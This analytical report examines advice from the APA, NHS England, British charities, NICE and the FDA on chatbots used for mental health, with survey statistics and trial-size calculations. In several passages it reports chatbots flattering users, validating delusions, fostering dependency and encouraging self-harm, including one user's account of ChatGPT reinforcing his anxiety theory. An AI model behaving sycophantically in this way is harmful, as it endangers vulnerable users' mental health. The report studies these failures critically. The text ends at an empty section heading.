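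*Ethical risk prevention in client generative artificial intelligence (genAI) use* (Im, 2026) adapts an existing risk management model for psychologists. The method has five repeated stages: gathering resources, watching for possible risks, appraising them, taking first steps to manage them, and seeking feedback. One such risk is that a chatbot may disrupt the relationship between patient and therapist. Im works through a worst-case example but does not test whether psychologists who follow the method prevent more harm.

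### The adjunct clause

In its first recommendation, the panel writes that chatbots and wellness apps should not replace a qualified provider but "may be appropriate as a supportive adjunct, not substitute" to continuing therapy. This includes ChatGPT, since the advisory defines "GenAI chatbots" as general-purpose systems and the clause lists them separately from wellness apps. In an example the panel gives later, a patient with social anxiety might practise introductions with a chatbot, as long as they eventually practise with people.

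The evidence that follows the clause concerns other products. The panel cites preliminary research that links purpose-built tools with user-reported reductions in stress, loneliness, depression and anxiety. It then states that these studies did not include general-purpose chatbots, and that even purpose-built tools lack large, high-quality trials. The panel supports the claim about better relationships with a 2016 trial of OurRelationship, which is a web-based programme, not a chatbot. The trial's lead author, Brian Doss, sat on the panel. The panel cites only one study of general-purpose chatbots, a qualitative study of ChatGPT, and describes the methods in this area as too weak for strong conclusions.

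The clause can therefore fairly be called a conditional endorsement without evidence. "May be appropriate" is cautious wording, but it still signals to psychologists that their professional body accepts the use under certain conditions. An adjunct is also an intervention, and it can make the main treatment less effective. For example, nightly reassurance from ChatGPT could undo a therapist's work with a patient who has obsessive-compulsive disorder. The panel raised a version of this problem when it noted that nobody knows what patients do when a chatbot contradicts their therapist. It also urged researchers to find out "which therapeutic contexts are safe and appropriate for the use of AI", although it had already described one as possibly appropriate.

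Researchers could test the clause by randomly assigning patients to therapy alone or to therapy plus ChatGPT. The number of patients needed in each group depends on *d*, the smallest difference worth detecting, measured in standard deviations. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

For *d* = 0.2, about the size of Tessa's effect on concern about weight and shape, this gives 392 patients per group, or 784 in total. A trial of that size is large for psychotherapy but possible. It could show whether adding ChatGPT helps or hinders the average patient, but it would be too small to rule out rare, severe harms. The panel cites no such trial.

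The case for the clause starts from the fact that patients already use chatbots. A flat prohibition may only teach a patient not to mention it again, and the survey of Belgian students showed that concealment is already common. A psychologist who accepts some use can read the conversations, correct bad advice and notice when the patient starts to prefer the chatbot to people. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a guide for primary care and psychiatry, also starts from the fact that patients use these tools. It advises clinicians to find out what a patient wants from the chatbot and whether it supplements or replaces professional care.

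Several organisations that wrote about the advisory also understood it as a warning. The University of Minnesota, which employs panel member Richard Landers, describes it that way in *APA Health Advisory Warns Against Generative AI Chatbots for Mental Health Care*. The Jed Foundation, a US non-profit for young people's mental health, welcomed the advisory in *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*. It attributed the possible benefits to wellness apps that form part of a wider plan of care, and discussed general-purpose chatbots under risks. That policy is sensible but stricter than the clause, which allows both kinds of product as adjuncts.

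Companies that sell mental health chatbots, such as Wysa, have more reason to stress the permissive part. Wysa's *American Psychological Association warns against AI therapy* (2026) reports the association's concerns fairly fully, then concludes that "responsible AI" still seems better than no support for people who cannot get care. That may be true for some people, but the adjunct clause does not support it, because the clause applies only to people who already have a therapist.

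The clause is realistic for patients who already use ChatGPT and intend to continue, since a therapist can treat the chatbot as an adjunct and monitor its use. But it is premature for a therapist to suggest a chatbot to a patient who has never considered one, because that adds an untested intervention. The clause permits both, and the panel seems to have expected both, since it tells clinicians to learn about apps "used or recommended". Limiting the clause to patients who already use chatbots would have removed most of the problem. It would also have ruled out the exercise for social anxiety, which sounds fairly harmless, but the panel could have named a few such exceptions.

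Clinicians also disagree about which people can use chatbots most safely. In UNC Health's *Should You Use an AI Chatbot for Therapy?*, Dr. Hall, a clinician, wants the same evidence of effectiveness as for any new treatment. For now, Hall considers it reasonable for someone with no diagnosis who is not in crisis to ask a chatbot for general coping tips. The adjunct clause instead applies to people in therapy, most of whom presumably have a problem that needs treatment. Both positions make some sense, because a therapist can notice when things go wrong and a person without a disorder has less illness for a chatbot to worsen. Neither Hall nor the panel cites a comparison of how often chatbots harm the two groups.

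### What 1,242 psychologists reported

In April 2026 the American Psychological Association surveyed US psychologists about what they were seeing in practice. *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap* (Dolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. The association emailed 22,455 licensed psychologists, drawn from state licensing lists and its own membership database, and sent up to five reminders. Removing bounced and duplicate addresses left 19,727 people, of whom 1,242 (6.3%) completed the survey. All the respondents had doctorates and were treating patients.

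In the association's survey, 77% of the psychologists who responded had patients who had discussed using AI for mental health or companionship. The association invited psychologists at random, but about 94% of them did not complete the survey. Psychologists who worry about AI, or whose patients talk about it a lot, may have been more likely to respond. The usual margin of error for a sample this size, about 2 points either way, does not account for this bias. *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) reports a similar figure from a European survey, in which 72% of 300 therapists had had at least one client raise the subject in a session. A therapy platform ran that survey, and it may have the same bias, so it only weakly supports the association's figure.

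The 77% is also a share of psychologists, not patients. If each psychologist saw 30 patients, and each patient had about a 5% chance of bringing up AI, about 77% of psychologists would hear about it from at least one patient.

According to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, 39% of psychologists had patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, 34% had patients who used it for self-discipline, affirmations or reminders, and 33% had patients who used it to help with their treatment. Fewer had patients who used chatbots for friendship (22%) or intimate relationships (13%).

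The survey also asked psychologists what they had noticed in patients who had continuing conversations with chatbots. The figures below come from the association's release, Dolan's article and epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026).

| What psychologists noticed in their patients | Share of psychologists |
|---|---|
| Talked about their mental health with a chatbot | 71% |
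| Felt supported or validated | 68% |
| Had positive communication with a chatbot | 49% |
| Used a chatbot to reinforce healthy coping skills | 41% |
| Developed some dependency | 36% |
| Had unhealthy communication with a chatbot | About 25% |
| Developed distorted thinking or delusions | 15% |

The first four figures are percentages of the psychologists whose patients had such conversations. The last three probably are too, although Dolan describes the 15% as a share of all respondents. Either way, the 15% is a share of clinicians, like BACP's figures on children, and not a rate of harm among patients. Psychologists also usually cannot tell whether a chatbot caused a delusion or merely agreed with one.

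Still, these reports deserve more weight than users' ratings of the same conversations, because psychologists are trained to recognise delusions, while a person who has one generally thinks the chatbot is right. Reports from 68% that patients felt supported or validated do not necessarily offset the harms, since a sycophantic chatbot can produce those feelings even while harming the patient. Reports from 41% that patients reinforced healthy coping skills are better evidence of benefit.

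Almost all the psychologists agreed that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs (97%), cannot treat conditions with enough nuance (94%) and may inadvertently encourage self-harm (89%). Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026) also reports that 85% worried about chatbots posing as licensed therapists. Near-unanimous agreement is less impressive when the question is what "may" happen, because even someone who thinks a chatbot encourages self-harm once in ten million conversations should agree that it may happen.

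The psychologists were divided on questions that required more judgement. While 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so. Two in five were optimistic that chatbots will be able to help people when no professional is available. Given the 54% figure, the adjunct clause seems close to the middle of opinion among those who answered.

Psychologists who were more familiar with AI tended to view it more favourably. Of those who used it at work at least monthly, 79% thought it would make mental health professionals more effective. Using AI may not have caused this view, since people who expect it to be useful are more likely to try it. Psychologists within ten years of their doctorate were less likely than more senior colleagues to believe that AI tools could be used safely in clinical settings.

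### From warning to instructions

The Psychological Association published its *Guide to Navigating AI-Generated Advice Thoughtfully and Safely* alongside the survey in June 2026. A panel led by Mitch Prinstein, the association's senior science adviser, helped to develop it. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* summarises which uses the guide accepts and which it advises against:

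| Uses the guide accepts | Uses the guide advises against |
|---|---|
| Organising thoughts | Diagnosing a mental health condition |
| Exploring evidence-based coping strategies | Interpreting psychological assessments |
| Preparing for appointments | Making major life decisions |
| Finding ideas to discuss with a clinician | Getting support in a crisis |

The November advisory already contained some practical advice for users, such as checking privacy settings and watching for signs of over-reliance, but most of it was about what to avoid. The guide goes further, advising people to request strategies that match research-backed forms of therapy and to prompt the chatbot to challenge their thinking or offer other perspectives. Scientific American adds that they should be careful about hidden assumptions in their questions. For example, asking why a friend is angry with them assumes that the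 friend is angry. The guide also recommends checking mental health information with a health care practitioner and limiting use so that it doesn't interfere with sleep, work or social life.

The association has now moved from warning people about chatbots to telling them how to use them more safely. The adjunct clause applied to people in therapy, but anyone can follow the guide, including the many users who have no therapist. A person who turned to ChatGPT because they could not get an appointment has no obvious way to follow one of the guide's main safeguards, which is to check the chatbot's answers with a practitioner.

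Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, told Scientific American that he sees nothing on the market with the expertise and safety that mental health support requires. The association published its guide to using such products the same week. His statement is consistent with the guide, which does not claim that the products are safe. Mind's warning and guidance were consistent in the same way.

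The association's article "Discussing AI use in therapy" gives clinicians similar advice. According to Sentio, a training organisation whose research features in the article, clinicians should ask about AI use at intake, in a way that makes it easy to admit. They should find out what the patient gets from the chatbot and whether any replies have made the patient feel worse. They can then invite the patient to bring conversations to sessions and offer coaching on prompts that challenge unhelpful thoughts. The article also states that the association does not recommend general-purpose chatbots for psychological treatment. Even so, a patient whose therapist has helped to write the prompts will probably assume that the therapist approves of using the chatbot.

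The Jed Foundation's response to the November advisory had already given young people usable rules, although Epocrates calls the guide the field's first attempt to give patients such rules instead of blanket warnings. The foundation suggested that young people use AI for brainstorming, practising skills or gathering general information, and take any extreme or confusing advice to a trusted adult. It called companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, too risky for minors. The Psychological Association's panel had asked for safeguards and independent testing for children and teenagers, but had not told minors to avoid companion chatbots.

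The association does not appear to have revised the advisory since November 2025. It has started a "digital badge" programme, which rates the scientific backing and privacy protections of mental health tools, including AI products. Rating scientific backing improves on the NHS's old app library, which did not require evidence that an app worked. But the association will face the same problem as NEDA whenever a company changes a product that already has a badge.

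### Whether safer-use advice reduces harm

Harm reduction is a public health approach that helps people who continue a risky activity do it with less danger, rather than only telling them to stop. For example, health workers give clean needles to people who inject drugs. Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* uses the term in its heading "AI Harm Reduction Tips". The university advises against using AI for emotional support, diagnosis, treatment or crises, then suggests limiting time with it and telling one's therapist about it. It also accepts AI for the sort of general guidance a person might seek from a friend. Many students would call that emotional support, so the distinction is hard to apply.

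The usual objection to harm reduction is that safety advice makes an activity look acceptable and so encourages more people to take it up. A simple calculation shows when this would cancel out the benefit. Suppose *N* people use chatbots for mental health and a share *h* of them come to harm. Advice on safer use lowers each user's risk by a fraction *r*, but raises the number of users by a fraction *g*. The number of people harmed changes from *Nh* to

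*N*(1 + *g*) × *h*(1 − *r*)

The advice therefore reduces total harm only if (1 + *g*)(1 − *r*) is less than 1, which means

*g* < *r* / (1 − *r*)

| Reduction in each user's risk (*r*) | Growth in users that would cancel it out (*g*) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |

This assumes that new users face the same risk as existing ones and leaves out any benefit they get from the chatbot. The American Psychological Association has not published an estimate of *r* or *g* for its guide, so both have to be guessed.

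The guide has probably added few chatbot users. RAND's surveys show that use among young Americans was already rising quickly before the guide existed, and few people are likely to start using ChatGPT because a professional body advised caution. The guide may also do little to reduce risk, because people who remember to ask a chatbot for opposing views are probably not those most at risk. Someone who is becoming delusional may see no need for a second perspective, and someone who is suicidal at night may not stop to rewrite a prompt. Limiting the time people spend with chatbots looks more promising, since Moore and colleagues found that some failures became more common with longer conversation histories, though people who have come to depend on a chatbot will find that advice the hardest to follow.

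Researchers could estimate *r* fairly directly by giving the guide to a random half of a large group of users and comparing the outcomes of the two halves. Until someone does, harm reduction is a much stronger argument for a public guide than for a therapist introducing a patient to ChatGPT. The guide mostly reaches people who already use chatbots. The therapist creates a new user, and no advice on prompts can make that patient's risk from ChatGPT lower than it was before the suggestion.

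## NHS England and British professional bodies

British patients get advice about chatbots from both the health service and professional bodies. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has told people not to rely on products like ChatGPT. But NHS services use purpose-built chatbots, including one from the company Wysa, and at least one large charity treats NHS adoption as a reason to prefer them. This is consistent with the warning if the purpose-built products have passed tests that ChatGPT has not. Wysa has passed some, but those tests show little about how often its users come to harm.

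### NHS England's warnings

In September 2025 Claire Murdoch, then NHS England's national mental health director, told The Times that people should not rely on chatbots for mental health advice or let them replace trusted sources. *NHS urges young people not to use ‘harmful’ AI chatbots as therapist* (Watling, 2025) quotes her citing "some alarming reports" of dangerous advice, particularly to teenagers and younger adults, but no trial or count of cases. She also argued that chatbots make mistakes and cannot see a patient's body language. The article includes a YouGov poll in which 31% of 18- to 24-year-olds said they would be comfortable discussing mental health with a chatbot instead of a therapist, though this figure does not show how many had done so or been harmed.

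Murdoch advised people to use only digital tools "proven to be clinically safe and effective". NHS England gave Beating the Blues as an example of an evidence-based tool. It is an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, so evidence for it doesn't show that any chatbot meets Murdoch's standard.

Adrian James, NHS England's national medical director for mental health, issued a second warning on Christmas Eve, which Newton (2025) reported in *Do not rely upon AI chatbots for mental health support at Christmas*. James had seen more vulnerable patients turning to chatbots over the past year in his own psychiatric practice. According to The Independent's *Officials warn against using AI chatbots when seeking mental health support*, he worried most about psychosis, because chatbots tend to agree with users and fail to challenge problematic thoughts. Moore and colleagues' tests on real conversations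 with deluded users later supported that worry. James also thought chatbots were especially likely to go wrong when "led off their script", a description that fits a rule-based chatbot like the original Tessa better than ChatGPT.

His warning was milder than the headlines. He called AI "a fantastic resource when used appropriately" and objected to relying on it for everything. He also directed people to the 111 phone line in a crisis, to a GP, or to NHS talking therapies, which people with depression or anxiety can contact without a referral.

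Newspapers reported James's warning alongside the Mental Health UK poll of 2,000 adults. According to Mental Health UK, 66% of those who had used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% said chatbots had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, 11% that they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% that using a chatbot had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

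These figures are alarming, but the one on psychosis is hard to believe as it stands. Since 37% of adults had used chatbots this way, it would mean that

0.37 × 0.11 ≈ 4%

of all UK adults had had psychotic symptoms set off or made worse by a chatbot. Only about 1% of adults or fewer have a psychotic disorder in a given year, so many respondents probably meant something milder or answered carelessly. The poll also pooled different products. About two-thirds of users had used general-purpose chatbots and 29% had used mental health platforms such as Wysa, so the results can't show which kind did more harm.

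NHS England does not appear to have issued a similar warning in 2026. It worked on public guidance with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. The guidance, published by the MHRA in January, lists five things to check before using a digital mental health tool: what it claims to do, whom it is for, whether there is evidence that it works, what happens to users' data, and whether it is regulated as a medical device. The announcement does not mention ChatGPT, which is not regulated as a medical device and has little evidence that it works as a mental health tool.

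The government has been more direct. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Mental Health* (2026), a written answer to Parliament that month, the health minister Zubir Ahmed wrote that ChatGPT and Gemini "may offer incorrect or harmful information" and are not regulated as medical technologies. He recommended the NHS website or a health professional instead. He had given a similar warning two weeks earlier in the department's *Mental Health Services* (2025), where he also described plans for a "digital front door" to mental health care in the NHS App.

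### Advice from professional bodies and charities

The Mental Health Foundation's *What is the role of AI in supporting good mental health?* gives some of the most permissive British advice. The charity says platforms designed for mental health are usually safer, and suggests that people who use AI consider them, "especially those being adopted by the NHS, like Wysa". For those who use other AI tools, it recommends asking specific questions, checking the answers against a reputable source, and stopping if they become dependent. It also suggests giving the chatbot rules, such as "only give me NHS approved advice". That rule may reassure users more than it protects them, because a chatbot can sound as if it is following the rule and still get the NHS's advice wrong.

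Rethink Mental Illness' *Mental health and AI chatbots* urges caution with ChatGPT and similar products, citing reports that they have validated psychotic beliefs and encouraged suicidal behaviour. The charity says that chatbots designed for therapy face a higher standard of oversight, but it doesn't recommend any of them. It promises to follow the evidence on how well they work and for whom. For now, it directs people to their GP or an established provider.

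The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) has concentrated on children. Besides the reports of harmful advice to under-18s, its 2025 survey found that 28% of therapists had clients of any age who reported unhelpful guidance from AI. Therapists quoted by BACP advise parents to keep parental controls in place and to ask about chatbots with curiosity. The association also wants the government to fund more therapy in the NHS, schools and community hubs. Children do need this therapy, but the association has an interest in the outcome because its members would provide much of it.

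BACP's *New guidance on safe use of mental health apps* supports the MHRA's advice, but it describes digital mental health tools as products that follow preset rules and do not use AI to make decisions, so its support does not extend to AI chatbots. The MHRA's *Digital mental health technology qualification and classification* also covers tools that contain AI algorithms or chatbots.

The British Psychological Society comes closest to the American Psychological Association's clause on adjunct use. Its president, Roman Raczka, says in *AI driven psychosis* (2025) that chatbots should "complement existing services" and not replace human support. He doesn't limit this to purpose-built products or cite a trial of chatbots used alongside existing services.

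| Organisation | Advice on general-purpose chatbots | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Psychiatrists | They lack safeguards for vulnerable children, and families should stick to trusted sources | Warning |
| BACP | Children's use carries real risks | Warning, with advice for parents |
| Rethink Mental Illness | Be cautious, and ask a GP or established provider for help | Warning |
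| Mind | Even casual use can cause harm, but people who choose AI need good information | Warning and instructions for safer use |
| Mental Health Foundation | Prefer designed platforms, and check what any AI tells you | Instructions for safer use |
| British Psychological Society | Use chatbots to complement existing services | Conditional endorsement |

None of the six recommends ChatGPT for mental health. The Mental Health Foundation mildly recommends Wysa, and its advice is the only advice in the group that names a product. Two other organisations have called for safeguards or raised concerns but give individual users little detailed advice. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* (2026) expresses "serious concerns" about safety and effectiveness. NCPS's *First blueprint to make AI mental health tools* announces principles for AI tools and warns of serious harm if developers set no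 clear boundaries.

### The British Psychological Society's 49%

In October 2026 the British Psychological Society published a poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, who reported a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of their own patients using AI. The figure excludes people without a therapist, though the headline of Newton's *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (2026) makes it look as if the society had measured how many people use AI.

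A practitioner can see such a rise even if clients' use of AI stays the same. Suppose 15 of a therapist's 30 clients use AI both last year and this year. Six mentioned it last year, but nine do this year because the therapist has started asking, so the number of known users rises by 50%. Press coverage of chatbots could have the same effect by making clients more willing to bring the subject up.

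Even so, use has probably risen considerably. RAND's surveys, which asked young Americans directly, showed a relative rise of 47% in a year. The two numbers are close by coincidence, since they come from different countries and age groups, but the American rise makes the British practitioners' impression believable.

The poll also found that seven in ten practitioners were somewhat or very concerned about clients using AI for mental health support. With 197 respondents, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way even if they were a random sample of the profession. Larger shares worried about the lack of clinical oversight (88%), inaccurate information (87%) and over-reliance (80%), and 76% of the practitioners asked said AI was negatively affecting clients' wellbeing. Oddly, these shares are all higher than the share who were concerned overall, possibly because only the concerned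 practitioners got the more detailed questions. If so, the 76% would be about 53% of the whole sample.

### What Wysa needed for NHS use

Wysa is a chatbot app that draws heavily on cognitive behavioural therapy. Its maker also sells other products under the same name, and the NHS's position depends on the product.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. NICE's *Digitally enabled therapies for adults with depression* allows the NHS to use two digital therapies while researchers gather more evidence. NICE put another, Wysa, under "research only" because the committee found too little evidence to recommend it for early NHS use.

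Wysa did better with a product that doesn't provide therapy. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) allows services to use the Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, and a competing product, Limbic Access, to collect information from people aged 16 and over before an assessment for talking therapy. Each company must be gathering the further evidence NICE asked for, and its product must have the appropriate regulatory approval.

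| Wysa product or use | Position |
|---|---|
| Self-help app | Consumers can download it. The company says it is not for crises and gives no clinical advice |
| Digital Referral Assistant | NICE allows NHS use while the company gathers evidence |
| Therapy for depression, with a practitioner's support | NICE allows research use only |
| Autonomous AI therapy programme | The company says NHS patients will get it only after proof of efficacy and a medical device licence |

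The approval for the referral assistant includes NHS England's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems, and usability. Wysa also says it was the first AI mental health app to meet DCB 0129, an NHS standard that requires manufacturers of health software to identify ways their products could hurt patients, reduce those risks, and document the results. This work is useful, and OpenAI has no comparable NHS approval for ChatGPT as mental health support. But a manufacturer can do this work without a trial, and the resulting list of hazards doesn't show how often patients are harmed.

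For digital therapies, NHS England also has its *Digitally enabled therapies assessment criteria*, which cover clinical content and evidence of effectiveness as well as basic safety and quality. Deprexis, an online programme for depression, met all three criteria for effectiveness but failed overall because much of its content did not follow the treatment protocols that NHS therapists learn.

Research on Wysa in the NHS has not been designed to detect rare harms. One study in NHS talking therapy services planned to recruit 100 people at five sites to test how well Wysa worked for referral and triage and whether it was useful for self-help. Even if all 100 had used it without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still have been as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

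### Whether NHS adoption shows that a chatbot is safe

NHS adoption is some evidence that a product is safe, because someone has looked for hazards and checked how the company handles data. A service that finds a problem can also stop using the product. In the digital therapies that NICE considered for depression and anxiety, practitioners check in with users by phone or message every week or two. NICE's committee relied on this monitoring when it concluded that such therapies could widen access while keeping patients safe.

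The self-help app on a person's phone may come without a practitioner. Someone who follows the Mental Health Foundation's advice and downloads Wysa because the NHS is adopting it could therefore be relying on approval of a referral form, or on safeguards that only NHS patients get. The old NHS Health Apps Library caused similar confusion by giving the same badge to products with very different evidence.

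Rethink Mental Illness's point about oversight also needs qualifying, because not every chatbot designed for mental health is a medical device. The MHRA notes that products classed as wellbeing or lifestyle tools may not have been through the same checks. Checks on medical devices also vary by risk class. *Demystifying clinical AI in mental health* (2026), NHS Providers' guide for NHS organisations, explains that makers of devices in the lowest class, Class I, declare for themselves that they meet the requirements, while an outside body assesses devices in higher classes. The guide tells services to ask suppliers what evidence of safety they have from real-world settings, which suggests that a device mark is not enough evidence on its own.

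The rules may also loosen. David Gilbert's *Unequal benefits, unequal harms*, a discussion paper that the Centre for Mental Health published in July 2026, cites a news report on draft amendments to UK device law. Under the draft, a chatbot for treating severe mental health problems could be in the same class as a walking stick, and the company that makes it could certify its safety.

Adoption would be much better evidence if the NHS and regulators reliably counted what went wrong afterwards. People can report harm from a regulated mental health tool through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. But Gilbert notes that officials have received fewer reports about AI products than they expected, while regulators abroad have seen an increase. Few reports could mean few harms or poor reporting, as at Veterans Affairs in the United States.

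A purpose-built chatbot may still be safer than ChatGPT. Gilbert argues that more constrained systems may be easier to audit and govern, and that the riskier products, which more people use, get less scrutiny. There is less evidence that purpose-built chatbots work better. Gilbert describes a 2026 trial by Kuta and colleagues that compared a purpose-built generative chatbot, ChatGPT and a control group. Depressive symptoms fell significantly in both chatbot groups compared with the control group, and many people dropped out of the purpose-built group. One trial of symptoms can't settle which product is safer, but it suggests that a chatbot designed for mental health won't necessarily produce better results.

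### Advice for people on waiting lists

The warnings are easiest to follow for people who can get other help. The Royal College of Psychiatrists found that 289,722 children and young people in England had been waiting more than a year for mental health treatment, and it fears that delays will lead them to turn to chatbots. It advises families to use trusted online resources, but Guy Northover, who chairs its child and adolescent faculty, admits that access to safe, evidence-based resources often depends on where people live or whether they can pay. An adviser to Samaritans with experience of mental health problems said that therapy is expensive, NHS waiting lists are very long, and a chatbot "feels a lot more accessible".

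In the survey for Mind, only about 11% of users had turned to a chatbot because they could not get formal support, and another 7% because existing support did not meet their needs. But people who cannot get care may include some of those with the most to gain or lose from using chatbots. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that a quarter of the 2,020 Bath students surveyed had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months. Among students with very low wellbeing, more than a third had done so.

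One reply is that a chatbot may be worse than waiting. That is a serious possibility for someone who is losing touch with reality, and James was right to single out psychosis. But the trial Gilbert describes suggests the opposite for people with mild depression, at least on average. A warning that does not distinguish between these groups will be too weak for people with psychosis or too strong for people with mild depression.

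Gilbert worries instead that chatbots will become a way to manage demand. Only about half of people in England with common mental health problems receive treatment, which is still mostly medication. If poorer patients get a free chatbot while others get a therapist, the health service may feel less pressure to provide care. BACP and the Royal College similarly respond to the waiting lists by demanding better services, and Mind wants same-day help in person. They are probably right about what the health service needs, but future services don't help someone who is deciding now whether to use ChatGPT.

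Gilbert's own experience shows why having a therapist matters. While he was struggling to come off an anti-anxiety medicine, ChatGPT told him that withdrawal symptoms were common even with small reductions and helped him plan the next one, which he found useful. Over the following weeks he turned to it more and more for reassurance, and it began to reinforce his theory that eye movements caused his anxiety. He sent the conversation to his therapist, who told him to stop. He later returned to ChatGPT during a setback and still uses it, though he no longer has therapy. A person on a waiting list could easily start the same way and become dependent on the chatbot without a therapist to notice.

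Better guidance would help some people who use chatbots for their mental health. The Royal College wants nationwide guidance that families can get quickly and free, and Mind has published advice on how to spot when AI is doing harm. The Centre for Mental Health's November 2026 briefing, *Digital and AI tools in mental health care*, calls for public guidance on general-purpose chatbots and for the government to regulate them. It finds that the established evidence is for tools that people use alongside human support, after a clinician or support worker has identified a need.

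That evidence suggests the NHS could offer people a purpose-built tool while they wait, with a practitioner who checks in every week or two. This arrangement would take far less staff time than therapy. If services also recorded who got better, who got worse and who stopped using the tool, they would start to collect the safety evidence that Wysa's approvals did not require.

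## The FDA and a purpose-built therapy system

Patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, can already get something close to that arrangement. Since late August 2026 Limbic, which also makes the NHS referral tool Limbic Access, has offered them Unpacked, a service in which an AI voice agent provides therapy by telephone under the supervision of licensed clinicians. The FDA has not authorised Unpacked but lets Limbic offer it while the company collects data. Limbic's researchers have also compared language models on their own with the same models inside the company's controls, and so measured a difference that advice about chatbots usually takes for granted.

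### What the FDA asks of a product that claims to treat

A company that claims its software treats depression is selling a medical device and normally needs FDA authorisation first. The FDA requires "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) describes three routes. The maker of a high-risk device has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness from scratch. The maker of a less risky device can use the 510(k) route, showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no such device exists, the company can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA classifies the device as a new type and usually attaches conditions, such as clinical data and warnings on the label.

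People in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so the FDA typically looks for a randomised trial with a sham, an app that looks much the same and takes as much time but leaves out the therapy. Tessa's trial, which used a waiting list instead of a sham, would not have met that description.

The FDA's rules also partly address the problem of products changing after their trials, which caused Tessa to fail. A company can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the updates it expects to make and the limits on them. The FDA reviews the plan once, and the company can then make those updates without a new application. Manufacturers must also report certain harms and malfunctions after a device goes on sale.

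By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital devices for mental health. On an app company's status page, *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition.

The FDA has cleared one app that lets patients talk to a language model, but it is for diabetes. Steptoe explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan that the patient's doctor sets, and the language model only handles the conversation. In therapy the conversation is the treatment, so a developer of a therapy chatbot can't separate the two as neatly.

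### An imagined prescription chatbot

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts how it should judge a purpose-built therapy system. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee's chair, the cardiologist Ami Bhatt, opened by ruling out discussion of broadly available AI tools, which would include ChatGPT.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical case that the agency wrote for the committee. An adult with major depression has become tearful under stress and keeps refusing therapy, but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes a chatbot, built on a language model, that imitates a conversation with a therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home.

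Committee members thought such a device could bring therapy to people who would otherwise go without, especially in rural areas. But they wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, partly to rule out physical causes, and to agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also wanted trials with a better comparison than a waiting list, and developers to measure how often the device missed signs of danger. Testing would begin with clinicians overseeing the chatbot.

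Craven (2025) reports in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that the psychiatrist John Torous asked what the chatbot should be compared with. A trial might compare it with medication, a walk, or a chatbot that talks about something other than health, and each comparison would test something different. Wayne Goodman, another psychiatrist, wanted the device to report back to whoever prescribed it, because he would feel responsible for the result, just as he would with a drug.

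The FDA then asked the committee to consider the chatbot with progressively fewer safeguards. It asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription to people with diagnosed depression, then about letting it diagnose and treat depression by itself, and finally about letting it do so for several conditions related to sadness. The committee considered all three much riskier than the prescription version. Goodman would not consider over-the-counter use for moderate or severe depression without a clinician. When the FDA asked about patients aged 21 and under, Bhatt replied, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say."

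For over-the-counter use, the neurologist Ray Dorsey wanted years of safety data on thousands of people, because hundreds of thousands would use the product. Even that would leave some doubt. If 3,000 people used the chatbot and none came to serious harm, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 0.1%. Among 300,000 users, that would still allow

300,000 × 0.001 = 300 people harmed

Of the versions for adults, the committee worried most about one that anyone could use for several kinds of distress without seeing a clinician. People already use ChatGPT in much the same way, though OpenAI does not market it as a treatment. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research non-profit, told the committee that the distinction between wellness tools and medical devices is flawed because a vulnerable user can go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

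Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that a company might use FDA authorisation as a shield, making it harder for people harmed by its product to seek redress.

### What the two professional associations requested

Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the committee that she expects FDA-regulated mental health chatbots to arrive eventually, although they are "not really what's on the market currently". *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices* (Craven, 2025) reports that she wanted regulators to consider how people actually use a product as well as what its maker intends. She also asked for stronger evidence before and after a product goes on sale, and for a public list of the products the FDA has cleared and those it allows under "enforcement discretion", choosing not to enforce requirements that would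 otherwise apply.

Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that current generative models can deliver mental health treatment, and she wanted the FDA to keep high-risk tools away from the public. She also asked for standard labels that list a product's uses, limits and validation studies. Clinicians currently bear most of the liability when a tool goes wrong, and Trainum wanted developers to take responsibility for its safety before releasing it.

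Wright's requests are hard to reconcile with the adjunct clause in the health advisory her association published the same month. A patient in therapy could reasonably wonder why the association asks for less evidence for a product that was never designed for treatment.

### Letting patients use a device before the evidence is in

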